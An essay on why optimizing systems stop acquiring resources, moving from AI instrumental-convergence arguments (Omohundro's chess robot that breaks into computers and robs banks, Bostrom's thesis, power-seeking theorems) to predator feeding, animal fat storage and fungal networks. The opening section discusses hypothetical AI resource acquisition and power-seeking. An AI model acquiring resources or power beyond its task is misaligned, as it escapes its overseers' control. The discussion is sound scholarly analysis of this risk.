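# Optimizing systems in nature and society that do not accumulate resources without limit

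## What it means for a goal-pursuing system to stop acquiring

An optimizing system is anything that reliably steers towards some outcome across varied conditions, whether or not it has a mind. A tree is one, because it still grows towards the light after losing a branch. So are a cat, a bakery, a tax office and the controller inside a refrigerator. They all use resources, such as energy, matter, money or computing power, and most of them stop gathering resources long before the supply runs out. A cat walks away from a half-full bowl, and a baker who could borrow enough to open a second shop decides to keep only one.

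A system shows restraint when it stops acquiring resources even though it could get more, whatever the cause. Someone who leaves a free buffet while there is still food shows restraint in this sense, whether she was full or late for a train.

According to a well-known argument, restraint should be rare, at least among systems that are very good at achieving their goals. The argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is gathering resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and says that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

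Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In the version in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computers to run its algorithms, and money would buy chess books and tutors. So it tries to get more of both, and since nothing in its goal counts against theft, it breaks into computers and robs banks. This behavior depends largely on the choice of goal, because a robot that must win as many games as possible has a use for every extra dollar. It seems that the robot would have much less use for extra money if it only had to win one game on Saturday.

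### Three claims inside one thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. As Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, there are several things whose attainment would raise the chances of an agent reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, and this implies that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. (He disliked the word "drive". Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, he remarks, though doing so serves most people's goals.)

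Money and foresight are useful for a wide range of goals, but not all. Both do little for an agent whose goal is to do nothing, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. They add that a thesis about goals in general could be true but irrelevant if real systems end up with unusual goals.

There is also a step in the middle of Bostrom's sentence, from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the sentence apart at that joint. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, and it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So it is worth keeping three claims separate:

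- Resources would help the agent reach its goal.
- The agent will pursue them.
- The agent will pursue them without limit.

The cat and the baker cast doubt on the inference that a system will pursue resources without limit because they are useful. They don't cast doubt on the usefulness itself, since the baker would still find extra money useful. Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" also leaves room for such cases, so the interesting question is what counteracts the tendency to keep acquiring.

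Thorstad's strongest claim concerns whether agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which is slightly different from whether they would acquire resources without limit. An agent could stop far short of taking everything and still disempower humanity permanently, so evidence of restraint in general is only indirect evidence about the danger he discusses.

### The stopping rule

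When should a system stop? The standard economic answer is that it should acquire until the benefit of one more unit no longer exceeds its cost. Write B(r) for the benefit of having r units and C(r) for the cost of getting them, both measured by how much they help or hinder whatever the system steers towards. Another unit pays as long as

B(r + 1) − B(r) > C(r + 1) − C(r),

and the system stops where that fails. (Benefits sometimes come in lumps, since half a bridge carries no traffic. Then the comparison has to cover bigger batches, and stopping makes sense only if no further batch of any size would pay for itself.)

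Omohundro's resource balance principle is closely related to this rule. It assumes a maximizer, meaning an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value by its own measure. Such an agent should shift resources towards whichever of its parts would add the most expected value if given a little more, until a little more would add the same amount in any part. Gathering resources can be treated as one more activity competing for the agent's time. Once an hour of gathering would add less expected value than an hour spent using what the agent already has, it should switch. The reasoning that produces the drive to acquire resources therefore also limits it, though it doesn't specify at what point.

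The rule is a way of tallying gains and losses, but neither a refrigerator nor a tree calculates them. An engineer chose when the refrigerator's compressor shuts off, and selection (the process by which variants that spread or survive better become more common) shaped the tree's growth. In either case, the stopping point may be wrong.

The inequality can fail in four ways, and these are the four causes of stopping.

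A goal-pursuing system can stop acquiring resources because its goal is met and another unit would add nothing. This requires a satiable goal, one that a finite amount of resources can fully meet. Catching the 9.15 train is such a goal, because one ticket is enough and a second would not help. In moral philosophy, Huseby (2017) quotes Joseph Raz's 1986 definition of satiable principles as those whose demands "can be perfectly met", after which nothing could satisfy them to a higher degree. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, speaks of "resource-satiable" goals and thinks some parts of human values are highly resource-satiable.

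A system may stop acquiring when the next unit would still help, but getting it would take too much effort or time, be too dangerous, or damage something else the system values. Thorstad's scruples about robbing the bank are an example, because the robbery would go against his own values even if no police were nearby.

A system can stop acquiring because others penalize or block further acquisition, for example by fining it, fencing off a resource, or claiming the resource first. One form of this is a sanction, in which one partner in an exchange penalizes another for taking too much or giving too little.

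A system may stop acquiring because it cannot get more, whatever it does. This is hardly restraint, since the definition covers only resources a system could get, but it belongs on the list because it looks exactly like the other cases from outside.

Two further ideas overlap with those in the list. A set point is a level that a system acts to restore whether the quantity rises above it or falls below it. Cruise control in a car is an everyday example, and *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, a 2014 review, uses it to explain the theory that bodies regain lost weight and lose gained weight. A set point is stronger than a satiable goal, because past the set level another unit does harm and the system works to get rid of it. The refrigerator doesn't meet this definition, because it cools a warm interior but does nothing about one that is too cold. Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means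 taking the first option that is good enough, even if further searching would find a better one.

Bostrom accepts most of this. His case for unlimited acquisition addresses both sides of the inequality. He expects mature technology to turn raw matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal, such as faster computing, backups or defences. He also expects that acquiring more resources will take far less from an agent once it can build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves as they go, since the agent supplies the resources for the first one and almost nothing for the rest. An agent that cared only about one small region of space would then still have a reason to harvest everything around it, if only to plan better for that region and to guard it. Impatience wouldn't stop it either. An agent that discounts the future places almost no value today on what a probe will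 bring in a hundred million years, but the same discount also reduces the present value of the resources needed to launch it.

Bostrom also says that expansion may not be worthwhile when the agent lacks cheap technology, or when competitors of similar strength have already secured the resources within reach. These cases cover stopping because of cost, other parties or inability. He disputes the remaining cause, a goal that has been met. Suppose an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips, and has made them. Bostrom argues in a footnote that if it maximizes expected utility, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, then check again, with each check adding a little less than the last. It would continue "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility". His argument is conditional on the extra resources having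 no relevant cost to the agent.

The footnote concerns an agent that expends nothing to acquire more. The cat, the baker and the refrigerator all expend something to get the next unit, so their stopping can't refute the footnote, and the footnote gives no reason to expect them to continue acquiring.

### Telling the causes apart

It is hard to tell why a system has stopped acquiring resources just by looking at it. To find out, an observer has to remove the presumed cause and see what the system does next.

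| Presumed cause | How to remove it | What happens if the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is met | Take away part of what the system has | It gathers again and stops at about the same place |
| More costs more than it is worth | Make the next unit cheaper | It takes more |
| Others impose a limit | Lift the rule, or take away whoever enforces it | It takes more |
| The system is unable to get more | Supply the missing means | It takes more |

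Taking away some of what a system has acquired doesn't show whether it stopped because its goal was met, since a system that stopped because getting more took too much effort would also replace the loss. A better test is to offer it another unit that takes no effort to get. A system with nothing left to gain leaves the unit (or, if it has a set point, takes it and then sheds it), while a system that was only saving effort takes it and keeps it. Thorstad's bank example is a thought experiment that removes a limit instead. "If I could get away with it" removes the limit that others impose, and he reports that he would still stay home, so his own values are the most likely explanation. This is weak evidence, because people are sometimes wrong about what they would do if nobody could stop them.

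Several causes can also limit a system at once. If a city repeals the zoning rule that keeps a bakery small, the owner may add one oven and then stop again because she is tired. In that case the rule was limiting her, and her tiredness set another limit just beyond it. If she adds nothing, the rule may have been irrelevant, or her tiredness may have been limiting her at exactly the same point. We therefore can't conclude much from removing one limit and seeing no change.

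A steady level also doesn't prove that a system is regulating itself toward a target. A person whose weight stays level for ten years may have a set point, a particular weight that the body acts to restore. Or the weight may have stayed level only because diet, habits and constitution happen to balance there, which researchers call a settling point. The difference shows only when something disturbs the balance. A lasting change of diet would move a settling point to a new level, whereas a body with a set point would bring the weight back. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* reports that studies that overfeed people find bodily responses opposite to those that dieting sets off, which is the kind of result the set-point theory predicts.

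### Which system, and what kind of evidence

A claim that a system has stopped acquiring needs to specify which system it means. A cat stops eating, but its descendants may still fill an island. A firm pays its surplus to shareholders instead of growing, but they invest the money elsewhere and the economy still grows. The same can happen within a single agent. Under Omohundro's principle, the chess robot's memory gets no more storage once the next unit of resources would do more good in another part, while the robot as a whole keeps acquiring. Restraint in a part can therefore serve expansion in the whole, so restraint at one level is no evidence about the level above it. It also helps to specify which resource no longer matters to the system, since a baker who turns down a second shop may be acquiring free evenings instead.

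Different kinds of evidence answer different questions about why systems stop acquiring. Field records show that systems stop under natural conditions, but rarely show why. On body weight, for example, Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, conclude that observational studies of large populations give no consistent evidence of biological control, and that surroundings and culture may override whatever control exists. Experiments can carry out the removal test by changing one cause and holding the others fixed, but usually for a short time and in an artificial setting. Surveys record how much people say they want, which may differ from what they would take. Case histories can follow a firm or an agency for decades and identify when someone lifted a limit, but several other things have usually changed in the same year.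 Proofs give certainty, but only about systems that satisfy their assumptions. The power-seeking theorems show that, under stated assumptions, most goals favour options that keep or increase power, defined as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of possible goals from a given state. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea behind these theorems, but observes that a result that relies on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can lend only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and environments.

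## Animals: field records, fat-storage models and feeding experiments

It is hard to tell whether a wolf that stops hunting is full or has run out of deer. Traditional foraging theory assumed that wild animals are always short of time, so that an hour of rest means an hour's food lost. If that were right, most animals that stopped eating would do so because they couldn't get more food, not because they had had enough.

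### How often wild predators have had enough

In *When carnivores are "full and lazy"*, Jeschke (2007) compared what predators kill in the wild with what they need. For 16 species of birds and mammals, he converted published kill rates into grams of prey per day and estimated daily needs from energy use, with an allowance for growth and reproduction. Averaged across species, the predators met their needs in 88% of recorded cases, with kills within 10% of the estimated need in 27% of cases and more than 10% above it in 61%. Wolves fell short in only 1 of 38 cases, while Arctic skuas, a kind of seabird, fell short in both of theirs.

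The average gives every species the same weight, so the two skua cases count for as much as the 38 wolf cases. A predator also counts as satiated if it kills at least as much as it needs, whether or not its stomach is full. For example, a wolf pack may kill enough but lose part of the meat to ravens. Jeschke did leave out studies that had calculated the kill rate from the predator's needs, since those would automatically have agreed with his conclusion.

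He also cites more direct observations. On average, only 13% of lizards and 16% of fish have empty stomachs (though a stomach with something in it may be far from full). In Rwenzori National Park in Uganda, lions in an area with superabundant prey ate only slightly more than another pride in the park. Plant eaters seem similar. In *Predicting Herbivore Feeding Times*, Jeschke and Tollrian compared the feeding times of 19 plant-eating species with the time each would need to fill up, and concluded that these animals usually reach satiation in the field. But a deer can fill up on poor leaves and still lack the time to find good ones. Carnivores are a better test because their food varies less in quality.

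A much larger set of data seems to show the opposite. Coblentz and Novak (2023), in *Predator feeding rates may often be unsaturated under typical prey densities*, worked with John DeLong to estimate how close predators come to their maximum feeding rate. Suppose that a predator searches an area a per day, that its prey live at density R, and that each catch takes up a handling time h. If handling took no time, the predator would catch aR prey per day. Since it can't search while it is handling prey, it catches only aR/(1 + ahR). The share of the catch that it loses in this way is the saturation index:

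I = [aR − aR/(1 + ahR)] / aR = ahR/(1 + ahR).

The index lies between 0 and 1. It also equals the predator's feeding rate divided by its maximum rate, which is 1/h. So a predator with an index of 0.06 eats at 6% of its maximum rate, and it would eat nearly twice as much if prey were twice as common.

Coblentz and Novak took a and h from 2,152 feeding experiments. Most had no field count of the prey, so they estimated R from the prey's body mass, using 5,985 records of how common species of different sizes are. Half of the experiments had an index below 0.06 at the median prey density, below 0.002 where prey were scarce (the 10th percentile of density) and below 0.57 where prey were abundant (the 90th).

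### Why the two findings differ

Most of the conflict comes from the definitions. Jeschke compares feeding with what the animal needs, while the index compares it with the most the animal could eat. For example, a predator that needed five fish a day, could eat a hundred, and ate six would be satiated by Jeschke's definition but have an index of 0.06.

The species differ too. Jeschke's predators were birds and mammals hunting in the wild, whereas the great majority of the 2,152 experiments took place in laboratories, with animals such as insects, crustaceans and fish. Coblentz and Novak also ran a separate analysis that included mammals and birds, and generally found them more saturated than other predators. So part of the gap is probably a real difference between kinds of animal.

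The laboratory setting could bias the index in either direction. Prey are easier to find in a bare tank than in a pond full of weeds, which makes predators look more saturated than they would be in nature. The estimated prey densities seem to introduce little error, because the index was about the same in 49 cases where researchers had recorded densities in the field.

Short trials have the opposite effect, because they can end before digestion starts to matter. Jeschke, Kopp and Tollrian (2002), in *Predator Functional Responses*, point out that an animal can hunt while digesting, though not while handling prey, but a full gut takes away its hunger. In their model, the maximum feeding rate depends only on whichever takes longer per prey item, handling or digestion, and for most predators that seems to be digestion.

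The difference can be large. By the figures Jeschke uses for the red knot, a shorebird that eats mussels, the bird searches 0.16 square metres per minute, handles a mussel in 0.01 minutes and digests it in 0.5 minutes. At 100 mussels per square metre, within the range of 10 to 5,000 that knots encounter, the index is 0.14 if h covers only handling time and 0.89 if it covers only digestion time. A trial too short for digestion to matter would therefore make a nearly full bird appear mostly unsaturated. How much this lowers the overall result depends on how many of the trials were that short.

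The index also covers only one prey species at a time. A fox that catches few hares may be filling up on voles. Coblentz and Novak acknowledge that a predator's total feeding could be closer to its maximum than its feeding on any one prey species is.

Coblentz, Novak and DeLong (2025) offer a way to reconcile the two findings in a later paper, *Simple, Universal Rules Predict Trophic Interaction Strengths*. They propose that predators have evolved to meet their energy needs when prey are scarce, and to approach their maximum feeding rate only near the highest prey densities they encounter. From these two rules they predicted a and h for 2,162 experiments. On a logarithmic scale, the predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.82 for a and 0.57 for h. The fit is loose, because the values range over many orders of magnitude and a prediction several times too high can still look good.

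Suppose the rules are right and prey are 90 times as dense in the best times as in the worst. If the predator just meets its needs in the worst times and reaches 90% of its maximum intake in the best, that maximum must be eleven times its needs. When prey are five times as dense as in the worst times, the predator can eat more than three times what it needs but only a third of its maximum, so both findings would be true of the same animal at the same time.

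### What a full gut explains

A knot that stops feeding because its gut is full isn't holding back; it can't take in more for the moment. To explain why it hasn't evolved a bigger gut, Jeschke borrows the biologist E. O. Wilson's proposal that animals' use of time and energy evolves to suit the hardest times. A large gut uses a lot of energy, and the animal can't fill it in a lean season, so over many generations its benefits wouldn't justify the energy it uses. When food becomes plentiful, the smaller gut limits how much the animal can eat, and it grows too slowly to keep up. A red knot needs roughly 8 to 20 days to double its gizzard from 4 to 8 grams.

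A full gut limits the size of a meal, but an animal that ate slightly more than it used every day would still get steadily fatter. Jeschke mentions that Wilson's principle does not account for animals storing a surplus as fat for hard times.

### Why animals stay leaner than they could

Fat keeps an animal alive when it can't find food. But it also makes the animal heavier and slower, and to build it up the animal has to spend time feeding in the open, exposed to predators. Biologists call this the starvation–predation trade-off. It implies that there is a best amount of fat, even when more food is available.

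A small example shows how it works. Let x be an animal's fat reserves in arbitrary units. Suppose that its risk of starving over a winter is 0.10e^(−x), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and that its risk of falling to a predator is 0.01x. The total risk is

D(x) = 0.10e^(−x) + 0.01x.

This is lowest where one more bit of fat reduces the first risk by exactly as much as it increases the second, so 0.10e^(−x) = 0.01, which gives x = ln 10, or about 2.3. The same calculation with other levels of danger gives:

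| Risk from predators | Best x | Risk of starving at that x | Risk from predators at that x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01x | 2.3 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 0.001x | 4.6 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| None | No upper limit | Approaches zero as x grows | 0 |

This is the stopping rule from the first section, with safety from starvation as the benefit and danger from predators as the cost. Reducing the danger tenfold only doubles the best amount of fat, because each additional unit gives less protection than the one before. But if the danger disappears altogether, every additional unit still helps a little, and nothing in the example tells the animal to stop. (A real animal would also use energy to carry the fat around.)

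Higginson, McNamara and Houston found much the same in a more realistic model (*Fatness and fitness*, 2016). Their simulated animal chooses at each step whether to forage or rest. Foraging does not always bring food, and a predator is three times as likely to kill an animal with full reserves as one with none. The best policy is to forage below a certain level of fat and rest above it. That level falls as foraging becomes more dangerous and is very high when predators pose no danger.

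Higginson and colleagues also found that too little fat is much worse than too much. They infer that selection against being somewhat too fat is usually weak, so tasty food could easily overcome whatever holds an animal's weight down. The small example has the same asymmetry. The total risk is 0.033 at the best x, 0.053 at 1.5 units below it and 0.040 at 1.5 units above it.

Starvation can determine how much fat an animal should carry even if few animals die of it, because the fat itself keeps them from starving. In the first row of the table, starvation causes less than a third of the deaths, but without it the best amount of fat would be zero. Higginson and colleagues use this point against the argument that famines killed too few people to have shaped human fat storage. It doesn't answer a separate objection from Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, that there is no evidence that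 people who survive famines were fatter beforehand than those who die. Famines mainly kill small children and older adults. If fat made no difference to who survived, famines couldn't have selected for it, however many people they killed. Shorter runs of bad luck in finding food still could have, and the main model of Higginson and colleagues represents those.

### Ducks with unlimited food

Zimmer, Boos and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks*, tested the trade-off on 42 teal and 28 tufted ducks. They kept the birds in outdoor aviaries in groups of 14 and gave them unlimited food. In three separate weeks over a winter, they drove a radio-controlled car at some of the groups until the birds took off. They did this in 15-minute sessions, either two or four times a day.

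Teal chased in two sessions a day lost an average of 45 grams, and those chased in four lost 57 grams, compared with 19 grams in the undisturbed group. Disturbed tufted ducks lost 117 grams, compared with 36 grams for undisturbed ones. The undisturbed birds probably lost weight because they also had to be caught and weighed. The disturbed ducks ate less during the week of chases, although the food was still there, and returned to normal afterwards.

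The energy the ducks burned by flying is unlikely to explain their weight loss, because the tufted ducks took off least often in the first week of chases, when they lost the most weight. Lack of feeding time is also an unlikely explanation, because the chases took no more than an hour a day and these species feed mostly at night. The weight loss also slowed sharply after four days, and in tufted ducks it stopped. Within each species, the disturbed birds ended each week with about the same weight per unit of wing area, even though they had started some weeks heavier than others. We would expect this if the birds have a set point and danger lowers it.

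The experiment had only one group per species in each treatment, so a peculiarity of one aviary could look like an effect of the car. Fear might also reduce appetite without making the ducks any safer. Zimmer and colleagues report that disturbed and undisturbed birds had the same levels of a stress hormone, which is some evidence against this. However, they calculated the 7 to 10% improvement in flying power from body weight and didn't measure escapes.

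It is less certain that losing weight helps small birds escape. The ducks lost enough weight for it to matter, but songbirds under threat typically lose only 2 to 5% of theirs. According to *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk*, a study of wild great tits, flight tests had not shown that short-term changes below 10% affect escape. There is evidence over longer periods, however. In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins compared the weights of British great tits since 1950 with the numbers of sparrowhawks, their main predator, and found a link between fat reserves and the risk of predation. These records are closer to natural conditions than an experiment with a toy car, but other things in the British countryside also changed over those decades.

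An animal can carry low reserves and still work hard for food. For *Early-life begging effort reduces adult body mass but strengthens behavioural defence* (2018), Dunn, Andrews and colleagues raised 32 starlings by hand and made some of them beg for 36 minutes a day instead of 18, for ten days. The birds that had begged more stayed lighter for the next two years, even with unlimited food for most of that time. As adults, the birds had to peck a key between 2 and 12 times to get food pellets. As the required number of pecks rose, the lighter group kept up its rate of eating better than the other birds did. Dunn and colleagues interpret this as compensation, since a bird with less stored fat has to be more determined to get its next meal.

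### One set point or two limits

The ducks behaved as if they had a single target weight that danger could change. Biologists disagree about whether human body fat has a single target.

Speakman and Elmquist argue that body fat has two intervention points. Below the lower one, the body resists losing more fat, and above the upper one, it resists gaining more. Between the two, the body doesn't regulate fat, and weight drifts with food and habits. They point out that Americans gain around 0.3 to 0.5 kg on average over the winter holidays and don't lose it again, whereas a strict set point should return them to their earlier weight.

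Leptin is a hormone whose level in the blood rises and falls with body fat. When leptin falls, people and mice become very hungry, but extra leptin has only a modest effect on those who already have enough. Under the set-point theory, this weak response looks like a fault, which researchers call leptin resistance. If the body instead has a lower and an upper point, nothing is wrong, because a rise in leptin above the lower point isn't supposed to set off a response.

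Speakman and Elmquist say such a system could have evolved because, over a wide middle range of body fat, the falling risk of starvation and the rising risk of predation roughly cancel out. In the small example above, the total risk stays between 0.033 and 0.037 from x = 1.5 to x = 3.3. They suggest that the upper point drifted after our ancestors became much safer from predators, because mutations that raised it no longer did any harm. By chance, some people inherited more of these mutations than others. Modern food pushes people towards their own upper points, which would explain why fewer than 40% of Americans are obese even though almost all of them have plenty of food available.

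Higginson and colleagues object that an animal should never be indifferent to its reserves, because today's reserves affect its chances tomorrow. In their model, a second threshold appears only if switching between feeding and resting is itself dangerous, for example because it means crossing open ground. The animal then does better by making fewer trips, so it feeds until its reserves reach the upper threshold and rests until they fall to the lower one. Both thresholds depend on both risks. If predators become rarer, both thresholds rise together, and even the thinnest animals should get fatter. Speakman and Elmquist reply that this link comes from the model's assumptions, and that the thresholds could vary independently.

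Higginson and colleagues are right about what would be best for the animal, but selection may be too weak to produce it where the total risk is nearly flat. Their finding that selection against excess fat is weak makes a loosely controlled upper limit more plausible. But they note that many people keep a consistent weight for years, which is hard to explain if weight drifts freely between two points. The holiday figures are also inconclusive, because a settling point, at which diet and habits happen to balance, could move after a change of habits. A better test would be to overfeed people slightly, return them to their usual surroundings, and see whether they lose the extra weight.

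### What happens when plenty never ends

One way to test the trade-off is to remove predators and make food easy to get, as people have done for their pets and largely for themselves. The small example predicts that animals will then fatten without limit. Many do become obese, but their weight usually levels off.

McNamara, Houston and Higginson (2015) offer an explanation in *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality*. They consider an animal that normally has to forage in dangerous places but occasionally finds a glut, such as a tree full of ripe fruit, and ask how fat it should get before the fruit is gone.

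Let A(x) be the animal's death rate when it forages just enough to keep its fat at level x. This rate includes deaths from starvation, obesity and predators. In normal times the animal does best at F_N, the fat level where A(x) is lowest. Let R(x) be its death rate when it rests at fat level x, safe from predators but still at risk of dying from starvation or obesity.

In a glut the animal quickly fattens up to some level y. It then rests and lives off its fat until it is back down to F_N, and after that it goes back to foraging. Fattening a little further gives it a little more time at rest, and during that time its death rate is R(y) instead of the usual A(F_N). If the resting animal burns fat at a rate b(y), a small extra amount dy lasts for a time dy/b(y), and so it changes the animal's accumulated risk of death by

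[R(y) − A(F_N)] × dy/b(y).

As long as R(y) is smaller than A(F_N), this is negative and more fat makes the animal safer. Once obesity has pushed R(y) above A(F_N), more fat does harm. The animal should therefore stop at the level F_G where

R(F_G) = A(F_N).

In words, it should fatten until resting is as deadly as its normal life.

With McNamara and colleagues' illustrative parameter values, F_N is about 0.20 units of fat and F_G is about 0.50. The death rate is the same at both levels, but the causes differ. Predators account for about 60% of deaths in normal times, while obesity accounts for about 86% when the animal begins resting after a glut.

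If the glut never ends, an animal that still follows the old rule will fatten to F_G and regain the fat whenever it drops slightly below that level. It never has to live off its fat, which was the purpose of storing it. It stays obese but doesn't keep gaining, because F_G is a fixed level. Its death rate should be about the same as that of its ancestors in the wild, with obesity replacing predation as the cause. If fat were less harmful, animals would store more of it, and deaths from obesity could even increase.

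In the removal test, the animal takes more when foraging becomes safe and easy, as expected if danger and effort had been limiting it. Its old rule still makes it stop, but at a new level that depends on dangers that no longer exist. An animal adapted to permanent safety would stop much sooner, because with the same parameter values the death rate at rest is lowest at about 0.24 units of fat, where it is less than half the rate at F_G.

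Limited evidence from captive animals fits this. *Kill Frequencies in Terrestrial Mammalian Carnivores* mentions lions that lost excess weight when their keepers replaced daily meals with a routine of gorging and fasting. We would expect something like this from the model, because the lions can use up stored fat during the fasts.

The model is simple, and McNamara and colleagues discuss several of its limits. They treat the harm from obesity as immediate, although it builds up over years. Hunter-gatherers rarely become obese, so it isn't clear how selection could have set a target weight that almost nobody reached. Speakman and Elmquist point out that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, carry enough fat to last three to six weeks without food, while one extremely obese patient survived a medically supervised fast of 382 days. It is also hard to think of a glut that would make it worthwhile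 to store enough fat for a year's rest. The model may therefore explain moderate fatness and the levelling off better than it explains extreme obesity.

### Food stores and territories

If animals limit their fat because it slows them down and makes them easier to catch, they should be less restrained about food they don't have to carry. Chipmunks, North American red squirrels and pikas (small relatives of rabbits) are useful comparisons because, as Speakman and Elmquist note, they get through the winter on food stored outside their bodies.

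In the small example, this greatly lowers the slope for the danger from predators, so a hoarder should store more energy than an animal of the same size that relies on fat. The slope isn't zero, because the chipmunk still has to go out to fetch each nut. Nuts can also rot or be stolen by other chipmunks. Theft could increase hoarding, because an animal that expects to lose half its store has a reason to gather twice as much. A large hoard may therefore reflect the risk of theft more than a large appetite. Animals also use stored food to support lactation, so part of what looks like one animal's surplus may feed its offspring.

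A researcher could test why a hoarding animal stops gathering by removing part of its store or adding to it, since the size of the hoard alone doesn't show the reason. If the animal is aiming for enough food to last the winter, it should replace what was taken and stop early when food is added. If it gathers for as long as the season allows, added food shouldn't change when it stops.

Feeding territories raise the same problem, because an animal that defends a patch of ground is holding food it hasn't eaten yet. Suppose a bird needs the nectar of 1,000 flowers a day. At 10 flowers per square metre, it needs 100 square metres. If the flowers become twice as dense, it needs only 50. A bird that wants just enough to live on should then give up half its territory, since a smaller area is easier to defend.

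But a territory can also shrink because richer ground attracts more intruders, and the owner can no longer hold all of it. Adding food while keeping intruders out can distinguish the two causes. If the territory still shrinks, the owner had enough and was saving effort. If it stays the same size or grows, intruders probably caused the earlier shrinkage. Removing the neighbours without adding food is a useful second check, because an owner that already has enough should not expand into the empty ground.

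## Mutualists: laboratory measurements of restraint between partners

Rival neighbours keep a bird's territory small, but a partner can set a limit too. Bacteria in a soybean plant's roots supply it with nitrogen, and the plant feeds them in return. Biologists call this a mutualism, an interaction between two species in which each usually does better than it would alone.

Each partner could often do better still by taking more or giving less. Suppose that k strains of bacteria share one plant. Helping the plant costs a strain c, and the healthier plant then provides extra food worth b, which all the strains share equally. The helper gets back b/k, so helping pays only if

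b/k > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a strain alone on a plant gains by helping. If five strains share the plant, a strain that helps gives up 1 and gets back 0.6, while the other four get 0.6 each without giving up anything. Selection should then favour strains that help less, even though all the strains end up worse off. Biologists call such strains cheaters, though bacteria don't intend anything.

Since many mutualisms are tens of millions of years old, something must usually keep the partners from taking too much from each other. An organism's own growth or behaviour may limit what it takes, even if its partner does nothing, or the partner may enforce the limit with a sanction. Researchers can distinguish these by removing the partner, or finding one that imposes no sanction, and measuring whether the organism takes more.

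This test shows what stops an organism now, which may differ from why the habit evolved. Sanctions over many generations could have produced restraint that no longer needs them, much as old dangers may explain where well-fed animals stop fattening. (Whether built-in restraint survives against greedier rivals is a separate question, which biologists have studied in viruses and plant roots.)

### A fungus that stops thickening its network

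The most detailed measurements of built-in restraint come from arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live in the roots of around 70% of land plant species. The fungi grow fine threads, called hyphae, into the soil to absorb phosphorus, which they pass to the plant. In return they receive sugars and fats, their only natural source of carbon. More hyphae absorb more phosphorus, so we might expect a fungus to fill the surrounding soil as densely as it can.

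For *A travelling-wave strategy for plant–fungal trade*, Oyarte Galvez, Bisot and colleagues (2025) built a robot that photographs growing fungal networks. They grew carrot roots and fungi in dishes with two compartments. The roots had to stay in one, but the fungus could cross a barrier into the other, which held phosphorus the roots couldn't reach. A sheet of cellophane kept the fungal threads in a flat layer. The robot could handle up to 40 dishes at once, taking about 150 pictures of each every two hours. Software then tracked every tip, branch and junction, about 500,000 points in a typical experiment.

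The networks spread as a wave. Growing tips advanced at the edge at a steady 0.28 millimetres per hour, and behind them the network thickened for a while and then stopped. Oyarte Galvez and colleagues describe this with two equations. Let n be the number of growing tips per unit of area, ρ the length of thread per unit of area, and v the speed at which tips grow. Then

∂n/∂t = αn − βnρ + (tips moving in − tips moving out)

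∂ρ/∂t = vn.

In the first equation, αn is the rate at which branching produces new tips, and βnρ is the rate at which tips disappear by running into an existing thread and fusing with it. In the second equation, the network gets denser only where tips are growing, since each tip leaves thread behind it.

In these equations, growth slows as the network thickens, because tips become more likely to hit a thread and fuse with it, so fewer survive. By the measured rates, tips branch at about 4% per hour, while fusion removes about 2% of them per hour at a density of 1 millimetre of thread per square millimetre. At twice that density, fusion would remove between 4 and 5% per hour, and tips would vanish faster than they branched. The main strain levelled off at only about 1 millimetre per square millimetre. On these rounded figures, fusion doesn't quite cancel branching at that density, so the movement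 of tips out of the area must account for the rest.

Free-living fungi, which don't depend on a plant, reach densities about ten times higher than mycorrhizal networks do. But they are different species that feed differently, so this comparison alone can't show why mycorrhizal networks stay sparse. The networks may just run out of food.

Oyarte Galvez and colleagues tested this in several ways. They varied the size of the carrot root and used both fast-growing and slow-growing kinds, which should have changed how much carbon the fungus could get, but the final density stayed about the same. They let two networks collide, which brings extra tips into ground that already has threads, and the merged network was no denser than before. They also grew the fungus without a root, feeding it a fatty acid instead, and it levelled off at the same density, so a plant can't have enforced the limit in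 that experiment.

The test without a root is the most direct, but it used only five dishes and one concentration of the fatty acid. The collision test comes closest to testing whether the fungus has a set point for density. It shows that the network resists becoming too dense, but a set point would also require the network to remove threads it already has, and nobody reports that it does.

### The price of phosphorus

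A follow-up by much of the same team makes the limit look less fixed. In *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth*, Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues (2026) estimated how much carbon a fungus uses and how much phosphorus it delivers while it grows. They trained a neural network to measure the thickness of each thread from the robot's pictures. Thickness matters because the carbon needed to build a thread depends on its volume and the phosphorus it absorbs depends on its surface area. By measuring the phosphorus left in the dishes, they found that the fungus absorbed about 3 nanograms per square millimetre per hour and passed nearly all of it to the root.

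On average, the fungi used about 3 grams of carbon for every gram of phosphorus they delivered. This exchange rate was about the same for five types of fungus, although some spread much faster than others, but it was higher with the faster-growing root. So it seems to depend on the plant more than on the fungus. (The figure of 3 is rough, because it assumes that half the carbon a fungus uses ends up in its body. The finding that the ratio stays constant needs only that this share doesn't change.)

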